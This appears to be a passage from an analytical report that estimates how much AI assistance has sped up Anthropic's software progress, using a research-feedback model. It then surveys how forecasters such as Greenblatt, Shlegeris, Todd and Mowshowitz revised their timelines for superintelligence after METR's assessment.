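With one reasonable change, this method gives an answer above one. Its weakest input is the staff's own estimate. Exaggerating by a constant factor would not affect the result, since 3 times to 6 times is also a doubling, but people may exaggerate more as they grow more enthusiastic. Both methods also assume that gaining a point on Anthropic's index still takes the same proportional improvement in software and training compute as before. If points have become easier to gain, software progress has sped up by less than these figures suggest.

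The speed of the change raises another question about the third premise. While the gain is below one, the growth rate in the research model can't rise faster than outside research inputs allow. If the rate of software progress tripled within a year, those inputs would have had to grow at least threefold, or ninefold if λ is ½. Anthropic may have expanded its experiments that quickly. The change may also have come from researchers suddenly adopting coding agents widely, which the model does not cover. Otherwise, the gain was above one for part of the year.

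A gain of about 0.5 seems most reasonable, and it fits what Cunningham and colleagues found in September. The evidence is too weak to rule out a gain of 0.2 or one slightly above 1.

### How forecasters reacted

Before METR's assessment, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might be starting an acceleration but that it was too early to tell. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt said afterwards that he had been seriously wrong and that the assessment made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. Shlegeris now puts the chance that an AI company builds superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. The result did not surprise Mowshowitz, who changed his views only slightly.

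Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's automation data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to full automation by the end of that year. The trend covers only a few months, during which the share went from almost nothing to a quarter. The last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

These revisions are informative because Greenblatt and others had already committed to lower figures. They are not independent confirmations, though, because the forecasters were all responding to the same assessment, and most of its evidence is secret.

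The most dramatic forecasts assume that the speed-up compounds. 80,000 Hours describes two years of progress taking one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. This requires the gain to exceed one and the generation time to keep shrinking. METR's finding of a doubled pace is consistent with that forecast, but also with a gain of about one half, where growth settles at a faster steady rate.
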